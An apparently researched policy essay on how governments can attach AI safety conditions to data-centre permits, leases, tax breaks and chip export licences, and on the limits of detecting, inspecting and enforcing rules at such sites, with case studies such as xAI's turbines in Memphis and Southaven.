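IFP supported the basic bargain but criticised the order soon after it came out. It wrote that the order opened federal land without a full plan for speeding up permits or addressing the turbine shortage, and that the clean-power condition ignored how much the industry would need gas in the near term. It also considered the security requirements too weak to keep out the most capable foreign hackers.

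Its alternative was a set of Special Compute Zones, each with room for at least 5 gigawatts of AI computing, about 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster in early 2025. The zones could be on federal land, beside existing nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, or in places with good geothermal resources. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and the companies would commit to much stronger security.

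Competition is the main reason to ask companies to make safety commitments. Suppose two developers each need three extra months to secure a data centre properly. If only one takes the time, it opens three months after its rival and may lose customers. Each might be willing to do the work if the other did, but neither wants to do it alone. Developers also have too little reason to prevent the theft of a model, because much of the harm would fall on the public.

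If a fast track saves six months for companies that secure their sites, a developer that does so opens three months before one that doesn't.

IFP wanted the government to create this advantage with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance industry for national defence. Under the act, officials could tell manufacturers to fill data centres' orders for turbines and transformers before other customers'. This would shorten data centres' wait for equipment, which faster permits cannot do, but other customers, including ordinary electricity companies, would wait longer.

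The think tank also suggests that the act's lending powers might let the government waive environmental reviews and override local zoning. That would make the offer much more valuable, but its legality is uncertain. All earlier projects under the act went through environmental review.

In return, companies would have to meet standards such as the Defense Department's highest security certification for contractors and the strictest federal baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. IFP concedes that even these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants government hackers to test the data centres and intelligence agencies to help screen staff and track equipment shipments. Companies can't easily buy this kind of help, so it adds to what the government can offer them.

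If the Carnegie figures grow in proportion to cluster size, saving a year on a 5-gigawatt cluster would be worth about $27 billion, which could pay for a great deal of security. But the zones' conditions mainly cover theft and sabotage, so a developer could meet them all and still release a dangerous model. Under the evaluation agreement in Biden's order, officials might at least have learned about such a model.

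Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie have also proposed fast-track permits with conditions. Judging by their figures, such a programme should probably start by making sure the government meets its deadlines, because it is hard to persuade applicants to accept even generous conditions if the promised permit arrives late.

### What the government has asked for since

President Trump's order of July 2025 offered companies much of what Biden's had, without the security and evaluation terms. According to the Federal Register text, it also told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies were to presume that support worth less than half of a project's cost did not by itself trigger environmental review. A future administration could use the same approach to offer loans with security conditions, without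 the delay that comes with federal land.

Agencies can still add safety terms to individual leases, and the order makes leases on military bases subject to security considerations. No later federal lease is known to require model evaluations. Agencies may have plenty of chances to add such a term, since DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* counts 17 data-centre campus proposals among the 35 developments.

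The permitting law of December 2026 contains a bargain over the electricity costs that new data centres add, according to the Associated Press's *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). Liu and colleagues report that the law also promises local authorities technical help with assessing projects, though the details remain unclear. Neither report mentions a condition about AI models.

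The permitting law shows that Congress can trade speed for commitments when voters care enough about the problem. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that it passed amid rising power costs and after a fight that deeply divided Democrats. The law also makes a later safety bargain harder, because companies now get tighter permitting deadlines and more protection from lawsuits without promising anything about their models. An agency can no longer offer these benefits in exchange for safety commitments.

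Congress could gain new leverage by requiring a federal permit for every large data centre, including those on private land. The *protecting communities from data center impacts discussion draft* from Senator Markey's office would require data centres that need more than 50 megawatts to get a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission. If Congress attached security or testing conditions to a certificate like this, companies could not avoid them by building on private land. But the conditions would be a legal requirement rather than an exchange for faster permits, and the certificate could add to the delay.

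### What local governments ask for

Counties and cities already bargain with data-centre developers. They can set rules for all developers in an ordinance or negotiate a contract with one. Many of these contracts, often called community benefits agreements, are hard to find because officials negotiate them in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements and Why It Matters* describes how researchers found eight in 2026, partly through public records requests.

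A later study, the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, compares ten agreements. Nine cover taxes, eight cover community payments, six cover water and five cover noise. None of the subjects compared concerns what the AI models can do or how well the company protects them from theft.

In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer will pay more than $110 million for schools, parks, a fire engine and other local projects. In exchange, the county will freeze its zoning laws for the project during construction, and it would breach the agreement if it later restricted the use of the site. DeKalb, Illinois, went further and exempted its developer from local ordinances passed after the project's approval, unless the developer chooses to accept them. These promises resemble the stabilisation clause in Próspera's agreement, and a local safety rule could conflict with them.

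Other agreements are hard to enforce. El Paso, Texas, can inspect the developer's data centre only once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. Pima County, Arizona, gave up the right to ask a court to make the developer keep its promises. In Marysville, Ohio, the developer can transfer the agreement to whoever buys its assets, and it doesn't need the city's consent. A safety agreement with the same clause could end up with a company that officials had never vetted.

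But local governments have also found ways to protect themselves after construction, and a national government could adapt these for safety.

| Local agreement | What it does | How a safety agreement could use the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | A bank guarantee secures the developer's payments | The company loses a deposit if it refuses an evaluation |
| Marysville, Ohio | The city can recover up to three years of taxes if the data centre stops operating for over a year | The company repays the value of its faster permit if it breaks its promises |
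| St. Louis, Missouri | An outside expert reports on noise every year | An outside expert checks security every year |
| Warrenton, Missouri | The developer pays more if it misses its jobs target | The company pays more if it misses a deadline for fixing a security flaw |

The St. Louis requirement is one of the conditions the city attached to the project's land-use permit. The AI Now Institute recommends conditional use permits of this kind for all data centres, because a local government can revoke one if the owner stops meeting the conditions. It prefers these permits to contracts. Its *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* points out that a contract covers only one project, and that a few residents may trade away concessions without involving the rest of the community.

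Yet even the AI Now Institute does not propose using these permits to control AI models. It wants local governments to deal with harmful AI through separate laws, such as bans on facial recognition or on software that landlords use to fix rents, and by attaching conditions when they buy AI systems. These measures can protect residents from an AI system wherever its servers are, but they would do little to stop someone on another continent from using a model to help build a weapon.

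### Could a zoning permit govern an AI model?

American local governments get their zoning powers from their states, mainly to manage how people use land. A county can limit a data centre's noise because the neighbours hear it. It could probably require fences, guards and fire protection too, since an attack on the building could endanger people nearby. It would have a much harder time showing that testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology relates to local land use.

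The US Constitution also limits what officials can demand for a permit. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a demand for land must be closely connected to the harm a project would cause and roughly proportional to it. In 2013, it extended this test to demands for money. A county can therefore charge a developer for repairing roads that the developer's lorries damage, but it might lose in court if it charged the developer to fund a national AI testing laboratory.

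Requiring the company to test a model does not directly take its land or money, so this legal test might not apply. The company could still argue that the county had exceeded its zoning powers, or that handing over confidential details of a model amounted to giving up property.

A voluntary contract gives both sides more freedom. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) notes that community benefits agreements are enforceable, but warns cities that sign one to avoid terms that could lead to a regulatory takings claim, in which an owner argues that regulation has in effect taken its property. The safest approach would be for the developer to volunteer a safety commitment and for the city to make clear that the permit does not depend on it, but the city would then have little to bargain with.

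Such an exchange also faces practical obstacles. Some developers apply for permits before they have any tenants, so nobody can tell the county which models the data centre will run. Those models may also change several times a year over the life of the building, which could be decades. The county could ask for an annual certificate from a qualified security auditor, much as St. Louis asks for a noise report, but someone else would have to write the standard the auditor uses.

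State governments have broader powers and can regulate AI developers directly, as California did with SB 53. They can also attach conditions to their tax breaks. Pennsylvania's governor has announced that data centres must provide information on energy costs, jobs and environmental protection to qualify for certain state incentives, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Adding a security audit to that list would be fairly simple, but a company could avoid the audit by giving up the tax break.

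A state could also pause data-centre permits and exempt companies that meet a safety standard. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium on these permits in July 2026. An exemption from a moratorium could be worth far more to a company than a slightly faster permit, although the company could still build in another state.

### If the federal government overrides state AI laws

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can pass a law that overrides it, which is called pre-emption.

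The order told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or the government's own use of AI. A federal law with these exceptions could override states' rules for AI developers but leave most of their power over data centres intact. States that still wanted to regulate AI might then try to do so through building permits.

Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety at nuclear plants, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new plants because the state's reasons were economic. By the same reasoning, a state could block new data centres to protect its grid even if Congress had put AI safety regulation under exclusive federal control, but a moratorium meant to make developers test their models would be much easier to challenge.

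A permit that openly required model testing would leave little doubt about the state's motive, although a state could try to hide its motive and judges are sometimes reluctant to look for one. The AI Now Institute suggests that states worried about pre-emption define data centres by the resources they use, for instance as "large-load customers". This could protect a rule about electricity but not one about AI safety, because a rule for every large electricity user can't sensibly include requirements for AI models.

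Attaching the condition to a tax break might not solve the problem either. In 1986, the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred companies with repeated labour violations from state contracts, because federal law already governed the penalties for those violations. A state that used its money to enforce its own AI safety policy could face the same objection.

### Which companies would accept

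A voluntary bargain is most attractive to the companies that need to change least. Suppose a fast track saves six months, worth $353 million, and requires strong security. A developer with good security might need to spend only $50 million to qualify and would accept, while one with poor security might need to spend $500 million and would refuse. The government would have given faster permits to the first developer without changing the second's security.

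The bargain also doesn't cover existing data centres. This may matter less over time, because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, equipment installed in the past year makes up about 70% of the total. But some new equipment goes into existing buildings, and companies could run their most sensitive work at sites without conditions.

Officials may also be tempted to keep ordinary permits slow, because a fast track that saves a year is a stronger incentive than one that saves three months. Households and factories that need new power lines would then bear some of the burden of AI safety by waiting longer for their permits.

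The revocation of Biden's order shows how easily a new president can withdraw an offer. If companies had already signed leases, the terms would probably have survived, because a lease is a contract. But the new administration could still have agreed to change the terms or declined to enforce them. A condition that Congress wrote into law would be harder to remove, though it would still need an administration willing to enforce it.

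The government also has more bargaining power before construction, when it can still withhold the faster permit and the company has spent little. Once the data centre is running, officials could threaten to cancel the lease, but the company may not believe them, because cancelling would put billions of dollars of investment at risk over what might be a minor breach. Smaller penalties, such as losing a deposit, are more believable.

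A government can recover some of its leverage by approving a large campus in stages. El Paso's agreement spreads its tax benefits over 35 years and several phases, each with its own terms. If a safety agreement worked the same way, a company that refused an evaluation could keep running its first building but would have to wait in the ordinary permit queue to build the second.

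## What can a government enforce on a data centre in its own territory?

A safety condition in a lease or a law only works if officials can tell when a company breaks it and can make the company comply. Governments have good tools for finding large data centres and shutting them down, but it is much harder for them to learn what an AI model inside can do.

| Step | Main tools | What they fail to show or do |
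|---|---|---|
| Find the site | Satellite images, permits, power records | Can miss small sites, and reveal little about the models |
| Learn what runs there | Inspections, operators' records | Rarely show what a model can do |
| Order a change | Licence conditions, court orders | Don't reach copies of a model in other countries |
| Compel it | Fines, power cuts, seizure | Fines may be too small, and a power cut also hits other tenants |

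### Finding the site

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their capacity from the images, permits and company statements. At launch, its database covered 13 large American sites with computing capacity equal to 2.5 million H100s, about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. According to TechSpot, the researchers also use land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so researchers can roughly estimate how much power a site can use from the size of its cooling system.

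Heat can also show when a data centre starts running. Satellite Vu, which sells thermal images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they often reveal this days or weeks before the operator announces it.

A host government can also ask the electricity company which customers have large connections, and it can send inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways for countries to check on one another, some of which need the suspected country's approval. A government doesn't need another country's approval to check a site on its own territory.

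But none of these methods can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model. The number of chips only sets an upper limit on what the site could have trained. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The planned ByteDance site in Malaysia would have about 36,000 B200 chips, each capable of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. If training used 40% of that capacity, the site would perform:

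36,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, the site would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. A Malaysian official who knew only the number of chips would know that the site could train a model with that much compute in five weeks, but not whether it had done so. ByteDance might have trained dozens of small models instead, or used the chips to answer customers' questions. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ greatly in how much they could help someone make a weapon.

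### What the operator knows

An inspector in a data centre sees mostly servers and cables. The operator knows much more, because it has to bill its customers and keep the machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using operators as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Airlines already play a similar role when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people.

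Under the proposal, operators would secure their sites, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check what those customers say they are doing, and restrict access for customers who break the rules. Before an operator let a developer start a large training run, the developer might have to prove that it had notified the government. The duties would cover only the few companies able to build the most advanced models.

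| What the operator can use | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Who is renting the chips | Partly, with false documents or a front company |
| Billing records | How many chips the customer used, and for how long | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | Probably whether the chips are training a model or running one | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
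| Code and training data | Much more about the model | The operator normally can't see them |

Training and inference look different because training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, while inference rises and falls with demand. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, researchers trained a classifier on technical data from more than 3,000 computing jobs, and it distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' work would be more varied.

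Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that developers must report by law. A classifier that got 5% of each group wrong would correctly flag nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs. Only about one in six flagged jobs would be a reportable training run, so the operator would need to ask customers for explanations before reporting anyone to the government.

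A safety regulator would often want to know more than the type of job, such as whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that operators couldn't check this without seeing confidential code or data. They hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually help, by using a protected area of a chip to prove a particular fact about a job, such as that a certain test took place, without revealing the rest. But they found that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

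Privacy is another objection. Customers may fear that an operator will pass trade secrets to a government, especially a foreign one with legal power over the operator. Heim and colleagues answer that the most useful records contain no code or data and that operators already have most of them. They add that privacy laws protect people more strictly than companies. Their answer is reasonable for a rule about large training runs but less reasonable for one about inference, where the data may include millions of people's conversations.

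The scheme is weakest where the operator and the developer are the same company. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep the two parts of such a company independent. They also want governments to inspect operators and possibly license them. Since five companies own most of the world's AI compute and several of them develop leading models, the scheme would depend heavily on these safeguards.

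### Ordering a change and compelling it

A host government can act most precisely through a data centre's operator, which can stop serving one customer without disturbing the others. The government can order the operator to reduce a developer's computing power while officials investigate, or to cut the developer off. Blocking one particular model is harder, because the operator usually can't see which model a customer is running.

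If the operator refuses to comply, the host can fine it. Fines are easy to adjust to the seriousness of a breach, but a profitable company may simply pay them. The host can also cut off the power, as Kazakhstan did to its registered miners. But this cuts off service to every customer of the data centre, which may include a hospital that has done nothing wrong. It also works poorly on a data centre that generates its own electricity, because the host would then have to stop the gas supply or send officials to shut down the turbines.

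Seizing the chips is the most drastic option. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, told Arab News in *Oil to algorithms* that Gulf governments could try to seize control of American companies' chips, but that the United States could withdraw export licences. A host that seized chips would need engineers, software updates and spare parts, and might never receive another shipment. If the seized servers held a readable copy of a dangerous model, seizing them could spread the model.

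A host that has promised investors stable rules may also owe compensation for any of these measures.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A government may be slow to enforce even a familiar rule, as the disputes over xAI's gas turbines show. American law generally requires a company to get an air-quality permit before building a large source of pollution, and turbines are much easier to observe than AI models.

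xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months in 2024. It used gas turbines on trailers to get power quickly. Local officials treated them as temporary and let them run without permits. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 turbines, along with thermal images that appeared to show 33 of them running. The county issued a permit on July 2 for only 15, about a year after the first ones had arrived.

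xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the plant's turbines wouldn't need permits either. It considered them mobile, because they were on trailers, and temporary, because each would stay for less than a year.

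| Date | What happened in Southaven |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's regulator says the trailer-mounted turbines are exempt |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs turbines without permits, according to the later lawsuit |
| March 2026 | Mississippi approves a permit for 41 permanent turbines |
| April 14, 2026 | The civil rights organisation NAACP sues over at least 27 turbines |
| October 19, 2026 | A federal judge refuses to let the Justice Department end the case |
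| October 30, 2026 | The judge rejects xAI's request to dismiss it |

The NAACP says the 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts and could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged figure as more than 5,000 tons, perhaps because it covers more turbines. Residents have also proposed a class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

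The NAACP could sue because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens enforce it. Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reports that the Trump administration asked to join the case to get it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP couldn't continue over the government's objection. Judge Debra Brown let the government join but not end the case by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She later ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. A company that relies on a lenient local official therefore takes a legal risk if a stricter federal rule also applies.

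xAI also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that xAI told the court that the US military relies on its Grok model for choosing targets. A government that depends on a model in this way has a strong reason not to shut down the data centre that runs it.

By early November 2026, no court had decided whether xAI broke the law in Southaven. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, xAI would owe about $3.4 million a day. The turbines might support 300 megawatts of data centre, after allowing for spare capacity, and a new data centre of that size would earn almost $20 million a day, based on the Carnegie figures. The maximum penalty would therefore take about a sixth of the revenue,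 and waiting for a permit could easily have cost xAI more.

Enforcement was also easier in this case in some ways, because anyone could photograph the turbines and residents could hear them. Congress could let private citizens enforce an AI safety law too, but they would find it much harder to discover that a company had skipped a test of its model. They would probably have to depend on whistleblowers.

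### Does a host gain power once the data centre is built?

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power can shift from a foreign company to its host country after the company invests. Before a mining company digs a mine, it can choose between countries, so a host has to offer good terms. Afterwards, the company can't move the mine, and the host can raise taxes or even take over the mine. The theory is called the obsolescing bargain because the original deal becomes obsolete (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004, *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*).

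Some foreign companies have protected themselves against host governments. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built up allies inside and outside the country. Anaconda, which had not built up domestic allies, received nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme partly by moving their drilling rigs abroad and cancelling new investments. Canada needed both the rigs and the investment to develop its oil fields, which the companies couldn't move.

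The theory fits manufacturing less well than mining. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that power does not inherently shift towards the host country. He concluded that the company's power may even grow where technology keeps changing, presumably because the host keeps needing new products or machines.

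An AI data centre's building and power connection have to stay where they are, but its chips age quickly and the owner must keep replacing them. Based on Epoch's figures, a 100-megawatt site might contain $3 billion of computing hardware and $1.4 billion of everything else. The table is based on the assumption that the hardware loses its value evenly over five years and the rest over twenty.

| Time since opening | Value of hardware | Value of building and power equipment | Total at risk |
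|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Two and a half years | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Five years, before new chips arrive | About zero | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Five years, after new chips arrive | $3.0 billion | $1.05 billion | $4.05 billion |

The host government's leverage should therefore be greatest just after a delivery of chips and weakest just before the next one, when the company can threaten to install the new chips in another country. A costly safety rule would be easiest to introduce soon after a delivery, though companies would remember this when planning the next one.

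The shortage of electricity strengthens the host government's position, because if a company leaves, a rival will probably want its power connection. A company's threat to leave would become more credible if connections were easy to get elsewhere.

Tenants can leave a data centre much more easily than operators, who are left with the building and the debt. A host government can therefore put strong pressure on an operator like Aolani Cloud, but that pressure influences a tenant like ByteDance only for as long as ByteDance needs Aolani's chips.

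### Which hosts gain leverage and which become dependent

Hosts that could easily replace a company that left are the most likely to gain leverage. In Northern Virginia, for example, many companies want the scarce power connections. A host with many users who need fast responses is also in a strong position.

A host becomes dependent if it needs the data centre more than the company does. A county that gets almost a third of its revenue from data centres can hardly afford to close them. An electricity company that has borrowed money to build a power plant for one customer can hardly afford to lose that customer. If the customer leaves, households may have to pay for the plant.

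Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes how Wyoming has reduced this risk. The utility Black Hills Energy requires very large customers to provide or pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Its original arrangement with Microsoft also let the utility use Microsoft's backup generators when demand was high. A state with such an arrangement can more easily be strict about safety, because the utility's other customers would lose less if the data centre closed.

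Some national governments host billions of dollars' worth of chips but still depend on foreign suppliers. The UAE can threaten to freeze payments or turn to Chinese companies, but it needs American licences to get more chips. Leicht argues in *Datacenter Delusions* that many countries buying compute are not on track to use it effectively or gain leverage from it. A host government can threaten to switch off a data centre that serves only foreign users, but the threat is weak if the developer has spare capacity elsewhere.

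Local governments often give away much of their leverage before construction begins. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* points out that secretive site selection makes places compete with one another and rushes officials into complicated deals. If officials promise not to change the rules, they may gain little extra power once the company has invested.

### Could a small host apply a safety rule?

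A small government could enforce some safety rules with ordinary staff. Electrical inspectors can check a site's capacity, and accountants can examine who owns a customer. Officials can start with Epoch's public database. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published methodology doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so the government would still need some expertise to check the results.

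Judging whether a model is dangerous requires much rarer skills. Evaluators need to know how to draw out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and may need experts in biology or hacking to interpret the results. Most small governments and many companies also can't protect a model against another state's hackers.

A government may find it easier to fund specialists than to recruit and keep them. A new 100-megawatt data centre could earn about $2.4 billion a year at first, so a fee of 0.1% of its revenue would raise $2.4 million, enough to pay ten specialists $240,000 each. But AI companies compete for the same people and can often pay more, and a country with one data centre might not have enough varied work to keep them.

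A small host could instead require a certificate from an approved auditor or accept test results from a larger country's AI safety institute. The host would need far fewer experts, but it would have to trust someone else's judgement. If the institute's government wanted the model released quickly, the host might have no independent way to check the results. Several small hosts could avoid this dependence by sharing a team of evaluators, as some small countries share a central bank or a court.

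Expertise also doesn't guarantee enforcement. Mississippi's regulator surely knew how to measure pollution from gas turbines, but it decided that xAI didn't need a permit for its turbines. A government that wants more data centres might interpret its AI safety rules just as leniently.

### Work spread over several jurisdictions

A developer can weaken a host government's control by dividing its work between sites. Suppose three countries each require a report on any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations at a local data centre. A developer that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations could do a third of the work in each country. Each site would perform about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so none of the three governments would receive a report.

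Heim and colleagues compare splitting a training run among several operators to the way criminals split a bank transfer into small payments to avoid attention. They argue that a well-chosen threshold makes this difficult, because a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above what current models use, a developer might need more than ten operators to stay below it with each, and few operators have enough chips. But this only hinders runs far above the threshold. A run of twice the threshold needs just three operators.

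Splitting a training run across data centres is also technically difficult, but possible. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way. An operator that owns all the sites can easily see the whole run, but a host that receives records only for its own site can't. If the sites belong to several operators, somebody has to combine their records, which raises concerns about trade secrets and competition law.

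A developer may also move a training run in response to an order. During training, it regularly saves copies of the model to recover from a breakdown. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could send them abroad in under three minutes. The extra data needed to resume training might be several times larger but would still take less than half an hour. The developer would then need enough free chips at the other site, which is a much bigger obstacle during a shortage.

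An order to halt a dangerous training run should therefore require the operator to block outgoing copies before anyone cuts the power. It should also forbid the developer to continue the run anywhere, though that ban works only if the host government can punish the developer.

Hosts could close some of these gaps by counting a training run's total compute, wherever it takes place, and sharing their records. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Until one exists, a host could require operators to report when a local job is part of a larger one. Network traffic would help check those reports. A training run at a single site normally exchanges little data with the outside world, so a heavy, steady flow to a data centre in another country could be a sign that the two sites are training one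 model together.

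## Which governments can reach a data centre on foreign soil?

Governments other than the host can also influence a data centre. The operator's home state can give the operator orders, the United States can refuse to supply more chips, and any country with valuable customers can keep a developer's models out of its market.

### Orders to the operator

American cloud companies run data centres in dozens of countries, and the United States can regulate these companies as its own nationals. To estimate how much computing this covers, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled a list of 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then read the news reports, government announcements and industry pages themselves. Reported investment in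 the projects totals $360 billion. The list runs to the third quarter of 2024 and includes sites that were only planned.

Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
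|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Because some operators are unidentified, the American share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. The study's estimate that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment is slightly too high, because it adds the American and Chinese shares even though most of the Chinese share is in China itself. Excluding Chinese companies' investment in China, the foreign share is about 49%.

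The sample may also contain too many government-backed sites and too few ordinary commercial ones, because the search question was whether a country had any "sovereign compute projects". Chinese projects are probably missing because little about them is public.

Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim authority over. They start with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add 48% of the rest:

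0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

Synergy's figure covers large data centres of all kinds. The Carnegie estimates put only about 11% of AI compute outside the United States and China. If American companies operate 56% of that, the share of AI compute under US authority rises from 75% to about 81%, so most of that authority comes from US territory.

For an individual host country, though, the operator's nationality can matter a great deal. India's data-centre policy and the EU's plan for AI both treat domestic data centres as a way to gain control over digital infrastructure, but an American company running one must still obey American law. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's approval.

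A host can avoid this by choosing a domestic operator, though the site may be slower or less capable. The host would probably still depend on the United States for chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed which ones it used.

The operator's home state still needs the host's permission to inspect a site. A tenant that dislikes the home state's rules can rent from an operator based elsewhere, as ByteDance did with Aolani. Even with legal authority over the operator, the home state needs a safety rule to enforce.

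### Conditions on chips

The US Commerce Department can refuse an export licence or grant one with or without conditions. The conditions can cover how the buyer secures the chips, which customers may use them and for what purpose. If a buyer breaks the conditions, the department can fine the companies involved or refuse further shipments.

In 2024, the department used this power to create a programme for trusted data centres abroad. An operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it allowed American officials to visit and passed a review of its security and customers. By joining, operators would have agreed to inspections that the United States could not legally carry out without consent.

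The Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for the United States' closest allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could import. Operators could exceed those limits if they met security standards. To qualify for the most generous terms, an American operator also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models.

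This would have come close to a worldwide security standard for large AI data centres, but it never operated. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies. The regulations formally remained until November 2026, when the Commerce Department removed them, including most of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights.

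The administration preferred to negotiate with individual countries. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. The American government said that American companies would operate the sites in the UAE and that the UAE would bring its security rules closer to American ones. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is about the number of chips ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia.

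Negotiated agreements can be stricter than a general rule, because the United States can ask each country for whatever that country is willing to give. But they are harder for outsiders to assess, since many details are confidential. The published conditions mainly concern theft, smuggling and Chinese customers. The same kind of licence could require an operator to serve only developers that had tested their models for dangerous abilities, but no such condition is publicly known.

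### How the November rule works

Morrison Foerster gives the November 2026 rule's threshold for serving Chinese companies as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For the B200, that is:

2,250 × 16 = 36,000

About 333 of these chips therefore reach the threshold, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 would exceed it more than a hundredfold. A developer running 333 chips at 40% of capacity would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's order had required a report. This makes the threshold far too low to single out the most powerful models. It is better suited to denying computing power to foreign rivals than to supervising the riskiest training runs.

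The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between sites. It also covers chips that start serving Chinese companies long after delivery, even if they have changed owners. A safety rule could copy these provisions, which deal with two of the gaps that weaken a host's control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance could presumably use Nvidia chips to recommend videos on TikTok but would need a licence to train a large chatbot on them. This exemption will be difficult to police because an operator would have to tell the two uses apart, usually without seeing its customer's code.

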